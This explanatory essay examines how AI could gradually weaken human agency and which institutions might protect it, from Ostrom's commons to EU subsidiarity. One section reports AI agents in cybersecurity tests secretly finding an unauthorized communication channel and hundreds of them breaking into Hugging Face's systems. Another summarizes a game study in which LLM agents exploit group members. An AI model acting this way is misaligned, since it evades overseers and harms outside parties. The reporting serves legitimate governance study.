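# Institutions that could preserve human agency in a society transformed by AI

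## Human agency and how AI could weaken it

Human agency is people's effective ability, alone and together, to shape the decisions and institutions that govern their lives. Tenants exercise it when they get a landlord to mend the roof, as does a village when it decides how much each household may fish, or an electorate when it votes out a government. In recent years some researchers have begun to worry that artificial intelligence could take this ability away without a coup, war or machine revolt. In this scenario, AI systems would take over work, then decisions, then much of the making of culture, because they did each better or more cheaply than people. People would still have their votes, property and legal rights, but using them would change little. This slow loss of influence is usually called gradual disempowerment.

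Economists, political scientists and AI researchers have proposed institutions that might prevent AI from weakening human agency. Some are old, such as fisheries and pastures that their users govern, or the principle that a higher authority should leave to a lower one whatever it can do itself. Newer ones include voting and funding rules from economic theory, assemblies of randomly selected residents, AI systems that deliberate or bargain on one person's behalf, and public funds that pay citizens a share of the wealth AI produces. Judging these proposals requires knowing what they should protect and how people might lose it.

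### Agency, welfare and rights

Agency is distinct from welfare, though the two are easy to confuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a survey of ways AI could ruin civilization, includes a future in which people remain numerous and materially prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over civilization's direction. They could all be well fed and healthy, yet live like children of rich and attentive parents, who may have every comfort and decide nothing. Conversely, people with plenty of agency sometimes use it badly and make themselves poorer.

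Formal rights are an equally poor guide, since people can keep formal authority after losing effective influence. The same analysis puts agency on a notional scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong effective influence), and counts a loss as permanent only when people have also lost every realistic means of restoring what they had. Nobody has measured agency on this scale, and a single number doesn't show how influence is spread or which decisions people can still contest. For example, a society in which one family directed all the AI might in principle score well on human influence even though almost nobody in it had any.

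Human oversight of an AI system is a narrower matter still. Engineers who work on oversight ask whether a person can inspect, correct and switch off a particular system. Even if they succeeded completely, and every company's AI did exactly what its owner told it to do, each company could still dismiss most of its staff for ordinary commercial reasons. The staff's problem would be the combined effect of all these systems, each working as intended.

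Handing over a decision does not always reduce agency, though. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of individual users of an AI assistant, defines an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it leaves the person with false beliefs, value judgments that are not really their own, or actions that do not fit their values. A navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars because GPS exists has lost only a skill. By contrast, a resident who wants to save a local forest from developers but has no time to write to the authorities might ask an AI to draft a public comment. If the draft misstates the resident's position, the resident loses influence despite still having the skill and the right to comment.

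Sharma and colleagues then rated 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI company Anthropic's assistant, for their potential to do this kind of harm. Severe forms appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical work. Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why. The ratings measure what a conversation could lead to, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. They also concern individual users, so they offer little direct evidence about economies or states. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had addressed that larger subject a year earlier.

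### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests tolerably well, but that nothing guarantees they will continue to. People keep these systems roughly aligned with human interests in two ways.

People influence governments, markets and culture explicitly when they vote, buy from one firm rather than its rival, or stay away from a bad film. They also influence these systems implicitly, without having to vote or even think about it, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. This implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. A government that wants tax revenue has reason to keep its population healthy and educated, and a firm has to offer wages and conditions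 that workers will accept. Rulers who order soldiers to fire on a crowd depend on the soldiers' willingness to do it, and officials who find a policy monstrous can delay carrying it out.

People have some influence over institutions because those institutions need them, and AI weakens that influence. When a system does a job more cheaply than a person, an employer who replaces the person is acting sensibly, and one who refuses may lose business to a competitor who doesn't. A ministry under pressure to process claims faster and a studio that needs more films have similar reasons to use AI. As these choices accumulate, institutions need people less and have less reason to accommodate them. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to invest in its citizens, as has been true of some oil states. AI would also write more of what people read and watch, and what spreads would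 depend less on human judgment.

The explicit hold then weakens too, because much of it depended on the implicit one. People without wages buy little, so they can put little pressure on companies by withholding purchases. Citizens can still vote, but the officials who carry out what they voted for increasingly rely on systems that neither voters nor officials can understand. Kulveit and colleagues add that incentives already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, such as products that exploit their weaknesses, and that AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human managers do.

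Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people lose influence in the economy, they also lose it in politics and culture, because these systems affect each other. Companies that grow rich through automation can pay for lobbying and media, the resulting laws and opinions make further automation easier, and the companies grow richer. People thus lose the means they would have used to reverse the change, such as voting to tax AI companies and return the money. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think the result could be effectively irreversible and call it an existential catastrophe, a term that researchers on such risks use for the permanent destruction of humanity's prospects as well as for extinction. The argument does not require an AI that deceives or disobeys anyone.

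How bad the end state would be depends on whether disempowerment is relative or absolute. In the United States, pay for work makes up somewhat more than half of national income, and household spending makes up about two thirds of gross domestic product. The first share roughly indicates how much production still depends on people, and the second how much it serves what people choose to buy. Suppose labour's share fell from 60% of output to 6% while output grew twentyfold. Workers as a group would earn twice as much as before, but their share of output would be a tenth of what it was. This would be relative disempowerment, since people would live better but have less influence over the economy.

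Absolute disempowerment sets in when people can no longer secure what they need. A doubled income does not help much if businesses run by AI bid up the price of land and electricity tenfold. Some critics dispute that relative decline must end this way. They compare humanity to the European aristocracy, which lost most of its share of power to industrial society while many aristocrats lived no worse, because trade with a more productive world made them richer too. This is a fair point about welfare, but it does not address agency, which the aristocracy did lose. It also assumes that the law will keep protecting the property of people who no longer matter much to the economy or the army, which aristocrats could not always count on during revolutions.

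### What the critics dispute

The economics blog Marginal Revolution raised an early doubt in *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), asking, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" Nobody steers the world economy, and cultures drift in directions that no one chose. But influence comes in degrees, and people can lose even a modest amount of it. The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises a stronger objection. The argument for gradual disempowerment assumes that today's institutions serve people well enough for their complaints to produce corrections, and if that assumption is too generous, the rest of the argument needs another look. The worry about AI would survive, since people who start with less influence have less to lose before they have none. But remedies that rely on existing institutions to repair themselves would be less likely to work.

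The most thorough criticism comes from Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, who argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave their social mechanisms underspecified. The only feedback they include makes matters worse. The public looks on as society moves towards disaster, although periods of rapid technological change have repeatedly produced organized resistance, from the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the screenwriters who struck in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. In these scenarios, AI also arrives in much the same way everywhere, although the European Union, China and the United States already regulate it differently. Jedlička expects a branching future in which backlash, regulation or open conflict could redirect the technology, perhaps before it reaches the abilities people fear.

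This seriously weakens the idea of a smooth, worldwide and unopposed decline, but it weakens the underlying claim less. Jedlička accepts that some branches may end in something like the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and that events could follow their outline for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Resistance can also fail. The direct effect of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, a revolt that a government puts down may strengthen the existing order, and people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies would have reason to side with them.

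Another difficulty with the historical examples is that the screenwriters, like most labour movements of the past two centuries, had something to withhold. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers. If AI can do the work, people may be as angry as ever but have much less leverage. Jedlička is probably right that people will push back, but whether they succeed depends on how much power they still have at that point, which is what the original argument was about.

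Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, tries to supply the missing mechanism and proposes a single causal chain. AI systems that allocate public resources according to what is conspicuous make human deliberation look like a drawback because it is slow. Governments therefore delegate more, people lose the capacity to decide for themselves, and eventually nobody can contest the decisions. The start of the chain is plausible enough. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay by OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes AI policy as already taking shape amid successive emergencies that crowd out long-run questions. But Sahoo calls this chain the primary mechanism of disempowerment, and every step in it reduces human agency further, so Jedlička's criticism of one-sided feedback applies in full.

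A conditional claim survives the criticism. If AI can replace people in most of the roles that make them necessary, and if nothing else gives them power, their influence will tend to shrink. Nobody knows how fast this would happen or in which countries. Institutions might change the second condition.

### Institutions and the people who act for others

Whether people should hand authority to AI became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over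 to AI*, he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task from beginning to end.

The distinction is sensible, but somebody has to decide where a task stops and government starts, and somebody has to be able to move that line back. This is a job for an institution, which is a lasting set of rules about who may decide what, by which procedure, and with what consequences. The rules may be formal, like a constitution or a contract, or informal, like a custom among fishers about whose turn it is at the best spot. A parliament is an institution in this sense, but a single wise decision by a minister is not, because nothing obliges the next minister to repeat it.

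Almost every institution larger than a village meeting relies on delegation, which creates the principal-agent problem. It is hard to ensure that someone acting for you serves your interests when you cannot see everything they do. ("Agent" here means someone who acts for another, and is unrelated to agency in the sense of influence.) Someone selling a house hires an estate agent, who knows the market better and may prefer a quick sale to a good one. Voters have the same problem with representatives, and shareholders with managers. The usual remedies are paying agents by results, inspecting their work, and having the power to dismiss them.

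AI can weaken each of these remedies. Inspection gets harder when the agent works faster than its principal can read and reasons about things the principal does not understand. Dismissing an agent achieves little if every alternative comes from the same few companies. An AI system that acts for a citizen also answers to the company that built it, whose interests may differ from the citizen's. Institutions also can't simply rely on users to notice bad service. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations the researchers had flagged as potentially disempowering. Only some users leave ratings, and a few may truly want to defer to the AI. Still, an institution that measured its AI agents by user satisfaction alone could reward those that disempower their users.

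### What a design has to do

Many institutions have been proposed, but convincing accounts of how they would work together are scarce. After a July 2025 workshop on society after human-level AI, Duvenaud said that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible course of events in which human interests are respected (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*). We can hardly expect a single design to supply one, but we can reasonably ask it to pass three tests.

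To preserve human agency, an institution must give people real influence, meaning that its decisions would have been different if people had wanted something else. A consultation with a million participants does not do this if the minister can shelve the results without explanation, but a small body with a binding vote may. It also matters who has the influence, since a rule can give great power to the few who understand it. And people's wishes have to be their own. A vote based on a false story from an AI assistant still counts, but it does little for the voter's agency.

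People also need to be able to find out that a decision has been made, challenge it before someone who didn't make it, and get it reversed without too much expense or effort. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to decide claims and offers a right of appeal. If the office no longer employs anyone who knows how to judge claims, appeals go back to the same system and the right is worth very little. Being able to reverse decisions matters even when most of them are good, because people may be able to delegate a great deal of power safely if they can take it back.

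Both of these have to last as AI improves, but many arrangements that seem reassuring do not. A rule that a human must approve every decision works when there are fifty a day, but at fifty thousand the human signs without reading. One answer is to hold back the technology. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed in November 2026, refers to limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Designers of institutions cannot assume that such limits will hold, or that arrangements which keep humans involved will survive competition with those that do not. So for each design they have to ask what people's power would rest on once nobody needed their work, and who would enforce it. The basis could be a vote, a legal title, a share of the income, or control over the machines.

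## How communities govern shared resources without a central authority

People who share pastures, irrigation canals and fishing grounds have governed them together for centuries, often with little help from a state. Economists call these common-pool resources because it is hard to keep people out of them and each person's use leaves less for the others. For a long time, many economists thought that users would ruin such a resource unless someone else took charge of it.

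The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the tragedy of the commons famous in 1968. Suppose ten herders share a pasture that already has as many cows as it can feed well. One more cow earns its owner 10, but it eats grass the other cows need, which reduces each of the ten herders' earnings by 2. The owner comes out 8 ahead, while the group as a whole is 10 worse off. Every herder faces the same choice, and if all ten add a cow, each earns 10 but loses 20, ending up 10 poorer than if nobody had. A herder who holds back while the other nine add cows ends up 18 poorer.

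A fine can remove the incentive to add a cow. If an offender has an even chance of being caught and the fine is 20, an extra cow costs its owner 10 in fines on average, which turns the gain of 8 into a loss of 2. But somebody has to spend days watching the pasture, and because every herder benefits whether or not they help, each would rather leave the work to the others. This is the original problem in a new form, and many economists concluded that only private owners or a government could solve it.

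In *Governing the Commons*, the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) collected cases in which users had successfully managed a shared resource themselves, along with others in which they had failed. She later won the Nobel prize in economics for this work. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) pointed out that people who can talk to each other take less from a shared resource and earn more together, although game theory predicts that unenforceable promises will have no effect.

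### A pasture, a canal system and a fishery

Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss Alps. Its families own their fields and gardens privately but share the forests and the high summer meadows. In 1483 the residents founded an association to regulate this common land, and a rule of 1517 forbids any citizen to send more cows up the mountain than he can feed through the winter. A local official fines those who exceed their quota and keeps half the money, which gives him a reason to enforce the rule. Violations are also easy to spot, because herdsmen look after all the cows together and the cows already have to be counted on arrival to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese.

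The villagers divide timber just as efficiently. A forester marks the trees that are ready, teams of households cut them and pile the logs into roughly equal stacks, and a lottery decides who gets which stack, so nobody gains by making one bigger than the rest. The villagers owned their fields privately, but kept the meadows in common because fencing off poor, unpredictable land would have brought them little. The meadows have stayed productive for centuries.

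Water is scarce around Valencia, in eastern Spain, and farmers have fought over it. In 1435, 84 farmers who shared two canals met in a monastery to write down who had a right to water, how they would divide it in bad years and what offenders would pay. To this day, when water is low, farmers along a canal take it in a fixed order. Each may use as much as their crops need but must not waste any, and anyone who isn't ready when the water arrives misses their turn. The next farmer therefore waits nearby and notices if a neighbour takes too long. In a severe drought, the crops in most danger get water first, whatever the order.

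The farmers on each canal elect a chief official, the syndic, who must farm land on that canal himself. On Thursday mornings the syndics of seven canals sit as a court outside the cathedral. The court decides cases on the spot, without lawyers and in front of other farmers, and the syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the judgment.

Castellón had a similar system, and its books of fines from the 15th century survive. Ostrom estimates that its roughly 1,000 irrigators had about 25,000 opportunities a year to steal water, and the books record about 200 thefts, or fewer than one per hundred opportunities. The guards surely missed some, but the rate would be low even if there were four times as many thefts. About a third of all the cases began with a complaint from another farmer.

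The fines were also small, although stealing a turn could save a season's crop, so the herders' calculation can't fully explain why people obeyed. Ostrom's explanation is that most people will keep a rule if they are confident that others are keeping it too. Guards deter a few would-be thieves, but they also reassure everyone else that others aren't taking advantage of them.

Mawelle, a fishing village in southern Sri Lanka, had ingenious rules too, but its fishery still failed. The fishers used nets half a mile long, and the beach had room for only two at a time, so they took turns in a sequence that gave every net a chance at the best spot at dawn. Paul Alexander, who studied the village for two years, never saw a dispute over the order, even though three men were murdered there during his stay. But the fishers could not limit the number of nets, when twenty or thirty would have been enough.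 A 1933 law capped the number at the 32 already in use, but officials did not enforce it. The price of fish then quadrupled between 1938 and 1941, a new road and an ice factory opened up distant markets, and by 1945 the village had 71 nets.

The fishers understood all along that there were too many nets, but they had no authority to keep anyone out. They petitioned the government four times before an official agreed to a limit, which did not last. In the 1960s two faction leaders used their contacts in parliament to register another 24 nets. The other fishers tried to skip these nets in the rotation, which led to a brawl at sea, and armed police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turn. By 1971 there were about 100 nets, and the average net was used seven times that year.

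### Eight principles and the evidence for them

The lasting institutions Ostrom studied had very different rules, but they all drew clear boundaries around the resource and its users. In Törbel, for instance, buying land did not give an outsider the right to graze cows. The rules suited local conditions and required more work or money from those who took more. Most people living under the rules could help change them, and the monitors were users themselves or answered to the users.

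Penalties started low and rose with the seriousness of the offence. In some Japanese mountain villages, a guard might settle a minor offence for a little sake, while the worst offenders faced banishment. Users could take disputes to a quick, cheap forum like the court in Valencia. Governments also left users free to organize themselves, unlike the government in Mawelle's case. Finally, large systems were organized in layers, so that farmers governed their own canal and the syndics coordinated the canals.

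Ostrom picked the successful cases because they had lasted, so they could not also serve as a test of the principles. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 later studies. It drew 77 cases from them and recorded, where possible, whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. It also split three of the principles in two. The totals below vary because few cases gave information on all the principles.

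| Principle | Present in successful cases | Present in failed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1. Clear boundaries of the resource itself | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
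| 4. Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Penalties that rise with the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Government respects users' right to organize | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Several layers of organization | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every principle was more common among the successful cases. The difference was clearest for monitors who answer to the users and for benefits that match contributions. It was least clear for layers of organization, where it could be due to chance. The 91 studies averaged 3.73 on a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). Nine theoretical works were the most critical, averaging 2.33.

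These are correlations, and in some cases cause and effect may be reversed. A study of 95 forests in India found more guards where the forest was in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards once they had a problem. All three reviewers also worked at Ostrom's university, although they tried to limit bias by following the original researchers' judgments over their own.

How success was measured matters more for human agency than any of this. A case counted as a success if the community had looked after its resource well for a long time, even if most users had little say. In 6 of the 26 successful cases with information on the third principle, most users could not help change the rules.

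### Many centres of decision

Valencia's canals are a small example of polycentric governance, in which many decision-making centres are partly independent, overlap, and adjust to one another. The idea comes from a 1961 article about American cities by Vincent Ostrom (Elinor's husband), Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren. Reformers at the time wanted to merge the many towns, districts and agencies of each metropolitan area into one government. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren argued that different services work best at different scales, and that separate governments could compete, contract with each other and take disputes to court.

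Elinor Ostrom and her students compared neighbourhoods in and around Indianapolis that had their own small police forces with similar neighbourhoods that relied on the city's large department. Residents with small forces generally reported service that was as good or better. This counted against the belief that merging police forces would improve them. But street patrols are easy for a small force to run on its own, whereas a crime laboratory is much cheaper to share.

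Supporters of polycentric governance think it protects agency because people who are badly treated by one centre can move to another. They also argue that centres can try different rules and copy what works, and that anyone who wants to seize control has to capture many offices instead of one.

Communities can also draw on what local people know when making decisions. At Port Lameron in Nova Scotia, fishers had divided their waters into zones according to which gear worked where. Canada's federal government disregarded such arrangements and began licensing fishers along the whole coast. Many people took out licences just in case. In neighbouring Newfoundland, the number of registered fishers rose from 15,351 in 1974 to 35,080 in 1980, though by one estimate only 11,197 people were fishing in 1980.

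### When AI agents choose their own leaders

Being able to leave a group protects people only if their leaving hurts its centre, the agent that decides for the members. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) works out when this is so in a game, then has AI agents play it. Running a group costs 1 per round, split equally among its members, so an agent alone pays 1 and each member of a group of *m* pays 1/*m*. Members also lose 0.6 per round by letting the centre decide for them. Joining is therefore worthwhile only in groups of at least three, where each member saves at least two thirds per round. The centre can exploit a member by taking 0.4 from them in each of the five rounds before anyone may leave.

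When an exploited member leaves a group of *m*, the centre's share of the cost rises by 1/(*m* − 1) − 1/*m*. This is a sixth in a group of three, but only about a thousandth in a group of thirty. The game has a 99% chance of continuing after each round, so the centre has to weigh the gain from five rounds of exploitation, worth 1.96 on average, against a lasting increase in its costs. In a group of seven the increase comes to 2.26, so the centre loses by exploiting a member. In a group of eight it comes to 1.70, so the centre gains. Larger groups therefore lower each member's share of the cost but are worse at restraining their centres. Thirty agents would need at least five groups for every group to be small enough to restrain its centre.

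The researchers ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents running on the language model GPT-6 Luna, over 20 periods of five rounds. All agents started under a single centre in half of the simulations and alone in the other half. Exploited agents always left at the next opportunity, though they might later be allowed to return.

Competing centres emerged, and in 117 of the 200 periods at least two groups of three to seven members existed side by side. But the groups repeatedly grew, exploited their members, lost them and formed again. After the first period, members were exploited 42% of the time in the runs that began with independent agents and 53% in those that began with a single centre. Centres took 92% of the gains from cooperation in the first set of runs and 104% in the second, which left the members as a group worse off than they would have been alone.

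The choice of model mattered too. When the researchers put 1,988 of the centres' decisions to GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, it chose to start exploiting someone in 42% of them, compared with 32% for Luna. Where only Sol chose to exploit, Luna's explanations tended to focus on the higher costs to come, while Sol's tended to mention that new or returning members would soon replace those who left, an expectation that weakens the threat of leaving.

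This is good evidence against relying on exit alone, but weaker evidence against polycentric governance, because the game leaves out most of what Ostrom found in Valencia. Agents could not see whether their centre was exploiting others, so they could not warn each other or leave together. They also had no court to complain to and no vote to remove a centre. The agents were also language models, which may not behave toward one another as villagers would.

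### Rules for agents that can be copied

AI agents can also cooperate effectively on things nobody asked them to do. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests discovered an unauthorized way to communicate. With no central authority directing them, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

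Rules that work for farmers may fail with AI agents. A farmer in Valencia has a reputation to protect among neighbours whose grandchildren will farm beside his own, but an agent can be copied, replaced or given a new identity. Törnberg would therefore hold the person or organization that runs an agent responsible for it.

Törnberg proposes seven principles, using scientific publishing as the example. Those who benefit from a shared good should contribute to it, so an operator of AI agents would have to earn credits by reviewing papers before submitting any. Authority should be accountable and open to appeal. Conflicting tasks, such as judging whether a finding is sound and deciding how much attention it deserves, should be kept separate. Judgments should come from independent sources, and those who find errors should be rewarded. People should set the goals and the acceptable risks, while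 the agents work out the methods. The rules should change as their effects become known. Törnberg runs an experimental journal based on these principles but presents them as hypotheses that still need testing.

Independent sources matter for polycentric governance as well. Ten ministries that rely on the same AI model are formally separate, but they may all make the same mistake at once. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) raise a related worry in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*. AI agents act faster than people can supervise them, so the usual proposal is to have more software police them, which leaves people with even less to decide. The paper instead favours many local trials in which people set the goals and audit the results.

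### Scale, ownership and local power

Ostrom's cases were small and unusually stable. The largest group had about 15,000 members, and in the communities that lasted, people expected their children to inherit the same land. A popular AI system may have hundreds of millions of users who will never meet. The usual reply is that large systems can be built from small ones, and some evidence supports this. In San Bernardino County, California, which is larger than nine US states, a single agency tried to settle the water rights of a desert region as if it were one underground basin. The effort collapsed in 1974, whereas water users around Los Angeles had succeeded by settling rights one basin at a time. Cox and colleagues think several of Ostrom's principles could plausibly apply at higher levels of government, but they could not test this because they reviewed only community-run systems.

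Layers help less with the problem of stability. Mawelle's rules broke down after fish became valuable and outsiders wanted a share. Cox and colleagues also cite studies in which contact with markets weakened cooperation, apparently because people came to depend less on the shared resource. AI could have this effect in many places at once. For example, a farmer whose income no longer comes from the land has little reason to help manage a shared canal.

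Another fair objection is that AI is not a common-pool resource. A cow eats grass that another cow could have eaten, but one person's use of a model does not wear it out, and a company can easily shut out anyone who doesn't pay. The herders' arithmetic does not apply to such software, though it may apply to things that AI uses up, such as river water for cooling data centres or the time of scientists who review papers. However, several of Ostrom's principles are about power rather than scarcity. If a town ran its own AI system, its residents would need monitors who answered to them and an inexpensive way to contest decisions, much as irrigators do.

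The more serious difference is ownership. Törbel's citizens hold their meadows by legal right. Even if nobody needed their labour any more, they would control the meadows for as long as the courts upheld that right. People who use a company's AI model have no such right, and the company can ignore any rules they agree among themselves. Ostrom's principles help people run something they already control, but they are much less help in gaining control of it.

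Some of the critics whom Cox and colleagues discuss accept that users should help make the rules, but warn that powerful residents can take over self-government while keeping its outward form. Clear boundaries on who may use a resource also exclude people. In Törbel, rights to the common land passed to men who owned property and remained citizens, and elsewhere in Switzerland poorer residents without full rights had little or no access to the commons.

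One remedy is to let people appeal to a higher authority, such as a court that protects the rights of every resident. But Mawelle's faction leaders got their way against most of the village by appealing to politicians. Any authority strong enough to restrain a local boss is also strong enough to help one, so much depends on when it may step in and what it must prove first. The principle of subsidiarity is meant to define when it should step in.

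## Subsidiarity: leaving decisions at the lowest level that can make them

Under subsidiarity, a higher authority must not take over what a lower one can do itself, but must help when the lower one can't. The word comes from the Latin *subsidium*, meaning support. A government that follows the principle lets a village run its own school, and sends money or teachers if the village cannot manage alone.

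The idea is much older than the name. The fourth-century BC Chinese philosopher Mencius taught that families should look after members who could not support themselves. The community should help if the family could not, and the ruler had to help only if the community failed. The ruler also had to store grain for the destitute, and could not tax people so heavily that they failed in their own duties. In *Subsidiarity*, the political philosopher Andreas Follesdal collects such traditions from several continents and describes the principle as a "rebuttable presumption for the local", meaning that a decision stays where it is unless someone gives a good reason to move it up.

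### From Catholic teaching to European law

The modern principle comes from the Catholic Church. Pope Pius XI set it out in *Quadragesimo Anno*, an encyclical (a letter to the Church) issued in 1931, when fascists ruled Italy and communists ruled the Soviet Union. Pius called it an injustice for a larger association to take over what smaller ones can do, and complained that the many associations once standing between the individual and the state had almost disappeared. *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle* (Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli, 2015) explains that Catholic teaching also requires the state to step in when the public good is in danger, for instance when one class is suffering.

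European governments wrote subsidiarity into the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 to balance the European Union's growing powers against the sovereignty of its members. Under the current rule, Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, the Union may act in areas where it does not have exclusive power only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objective themselves, whether nationally, regionally or locally, and the Union can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) gives an example. The Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed common rules for information services on rivers and canals, arguing that over 75% of inland shipping in the EU crosses a border, but Sweden's parliament objected.

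This article permits the EU to act only where the member states fall short and the Union would do better. The Institute of Economic Affairs, in *Subsidiarity needs to take its rightful place*, misreads it as obliging the EU to act wherever it believes it would be more effective. But the institute is right that the idea of subsidiarity changed between 1931 and 1992. Pius wanted to protect small associations because people need them to live well, whereas the treaty mainly concerns who can achieve a given objective.

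Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, finds two separate justifications for subsidiarity in Follesdal's earlier work. One is that authority should be allocated effectively, to the lowest level that can exercise it well. This is often a low level because local people know local conditions. The other is that self-government is valuable in itself, so a community may reasonably want to run its own affairs even if someone else would run them better. In practice the two usually support the same decision. They conflict when, say, a village draws up a poor bus timetable and a regional office could draw up a good one. Effective allocation favours giving the job to the office, but the villagers might still want to keep it.

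Neither justification settles which group counts as the lower level. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch (2016) find subsidiarity an attractive starting point, because self-government tends to mean more on a smaller scale, but indeterminate. In South Africa, defenders of apartheid used a version of the principle to justify the "homelands", units that the government had created and forced black South Africans into. Follesdal therefore distinguishes between versions that shield local units from interference and versions that promote the interests of the people inside them. He finds the second kind more convincing, although it gives local authorities weaker protection. It is also the kind that matters for human agency, since a town can be free of outside control while most of its residents have no say.

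### Technology companies as the highest level

Pope Leo XIV applied subsidiarity to AI in *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026). He begins with the traditional teaching that higher authorities should protect and coordinate what individuals, families, local communities and associations do, without supplanting them (paragraph 68). The state must intervene when necessary, but it must not permanently replace them or use subsidiarity as an excuse to withdraw (69). Decisions belong as close as possible to the people involved, so that people take part in decisions rather than simply learning of them afterwards (70).

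In paragraph 71, Leo argues that large economic and technological companies have replaced the state as the highest level in digital life. They hold the expertise and the data, and decide who gets access, what becomes visible, how people interact and even what economic opportunities people have. Earlier in the letter, he points out that many of these companies have more resources than many governments.

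Leo wants such companies to stop imposing their decisions from above without explanation. He asks for transparency, accountability and meaningful participation, and names four safeguards: independent checks, transparency about algorithms, equitable access to data, and means of recourse. In paragraph 72 he gives states and international institutions the job of making rules to ensure that local communities, schools, universities, religious institutions and associations have a voice in choices about employment, services, data and digital environments.

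Suppose a school uses an AI tutor, and its maker changes how the tutor marks essays. With Leo's safeguards, teachers would know about the change, outside experts could test whether the marking was fair, the school could compare its results with those of other schools, and a pupil could contest a mark. These safeguards would help people discover and challenge a bad decision, but the company would still have made it, and none of them would let the teachers refuse it. "Meaningful participation" could include a right to refuse, but Leo does not specify a vote or a veto.

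The political scientist Jan Zielonka, writing in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita in 2026, agrees with the pope that control over AI should exist at many levels, but points out that only states make law, not municipalities, associations or families. Parents can forbid their children to use the internet at home, but they cannot control what happens at school or in a café. Zielonka also doubts that states can do the job. He compares the EU's AI Act to traffic rules for horse-drawn carts passed when cars are already on the road. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024.

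Leo also relies on states to make the rules, so he and Zielonka disagree less about law than it may seem. But Zielonka's point is uncomfortable for subsidiarity, because a school or town has a say over a technology company only if a national or European legislature grants it one, and the legislature can take it away again. His complaint about speed applies to some laws more than others. Rules about what a technology may do go out of date quickly, but a law that let schools reject marking software would not need rewriting for every new model.

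### What the yellow card achieved

The EU has tried to enforce subsidiarity by law, and its record is discouraging. Under the Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, national parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposed EU law breaches the principle. Each country has two votes, split between the chambers if its parliament has two. Objections from a third of the votes (less for some police and justice matters) trigger a "yellow card", which requires the Commission to review the proposal. The Commission may still keep it unchanged if it gives reasons.

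According to the European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025), national parliaments had submitted 577 objections since 2009 but reached the threshold only three times. They had never triggered an "orange card", which takes a majority of the votes and makes it easier for EU lawmakers to reject a proposal.

The first yellow card came in 2012, against a proposed regulation on the right to strike. The news report *More than one in three national Parliaments rejects the European Commission's proposal* describes how the parliaments needed 18 of the 54 votes then available and got 19, from twelve countries. The Commission withdrew the regulation, but said it did so because national governments did not support it. It did not accept that the regulation had breached subsidiarity. Rost cites legal scholars who found that most of the parliaments'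 objections were really about whether the regulation was a good idea.

In 2013 the parliaments objected to a European public prosecutor's office. The Commission kept its proposal, and in 2017 twenty countries set up the office among themselves, so those that did not want it could stay out. The third card came when parliaments in 11 countries sent 14 objections to new rules for workers whom employers send temporarily to another member state. The objections had no effect, and the rules became law in 2018. Two subsidiarity disputes that grew out of the procedure reached the EU's Court of Justice, which found no violation in either.

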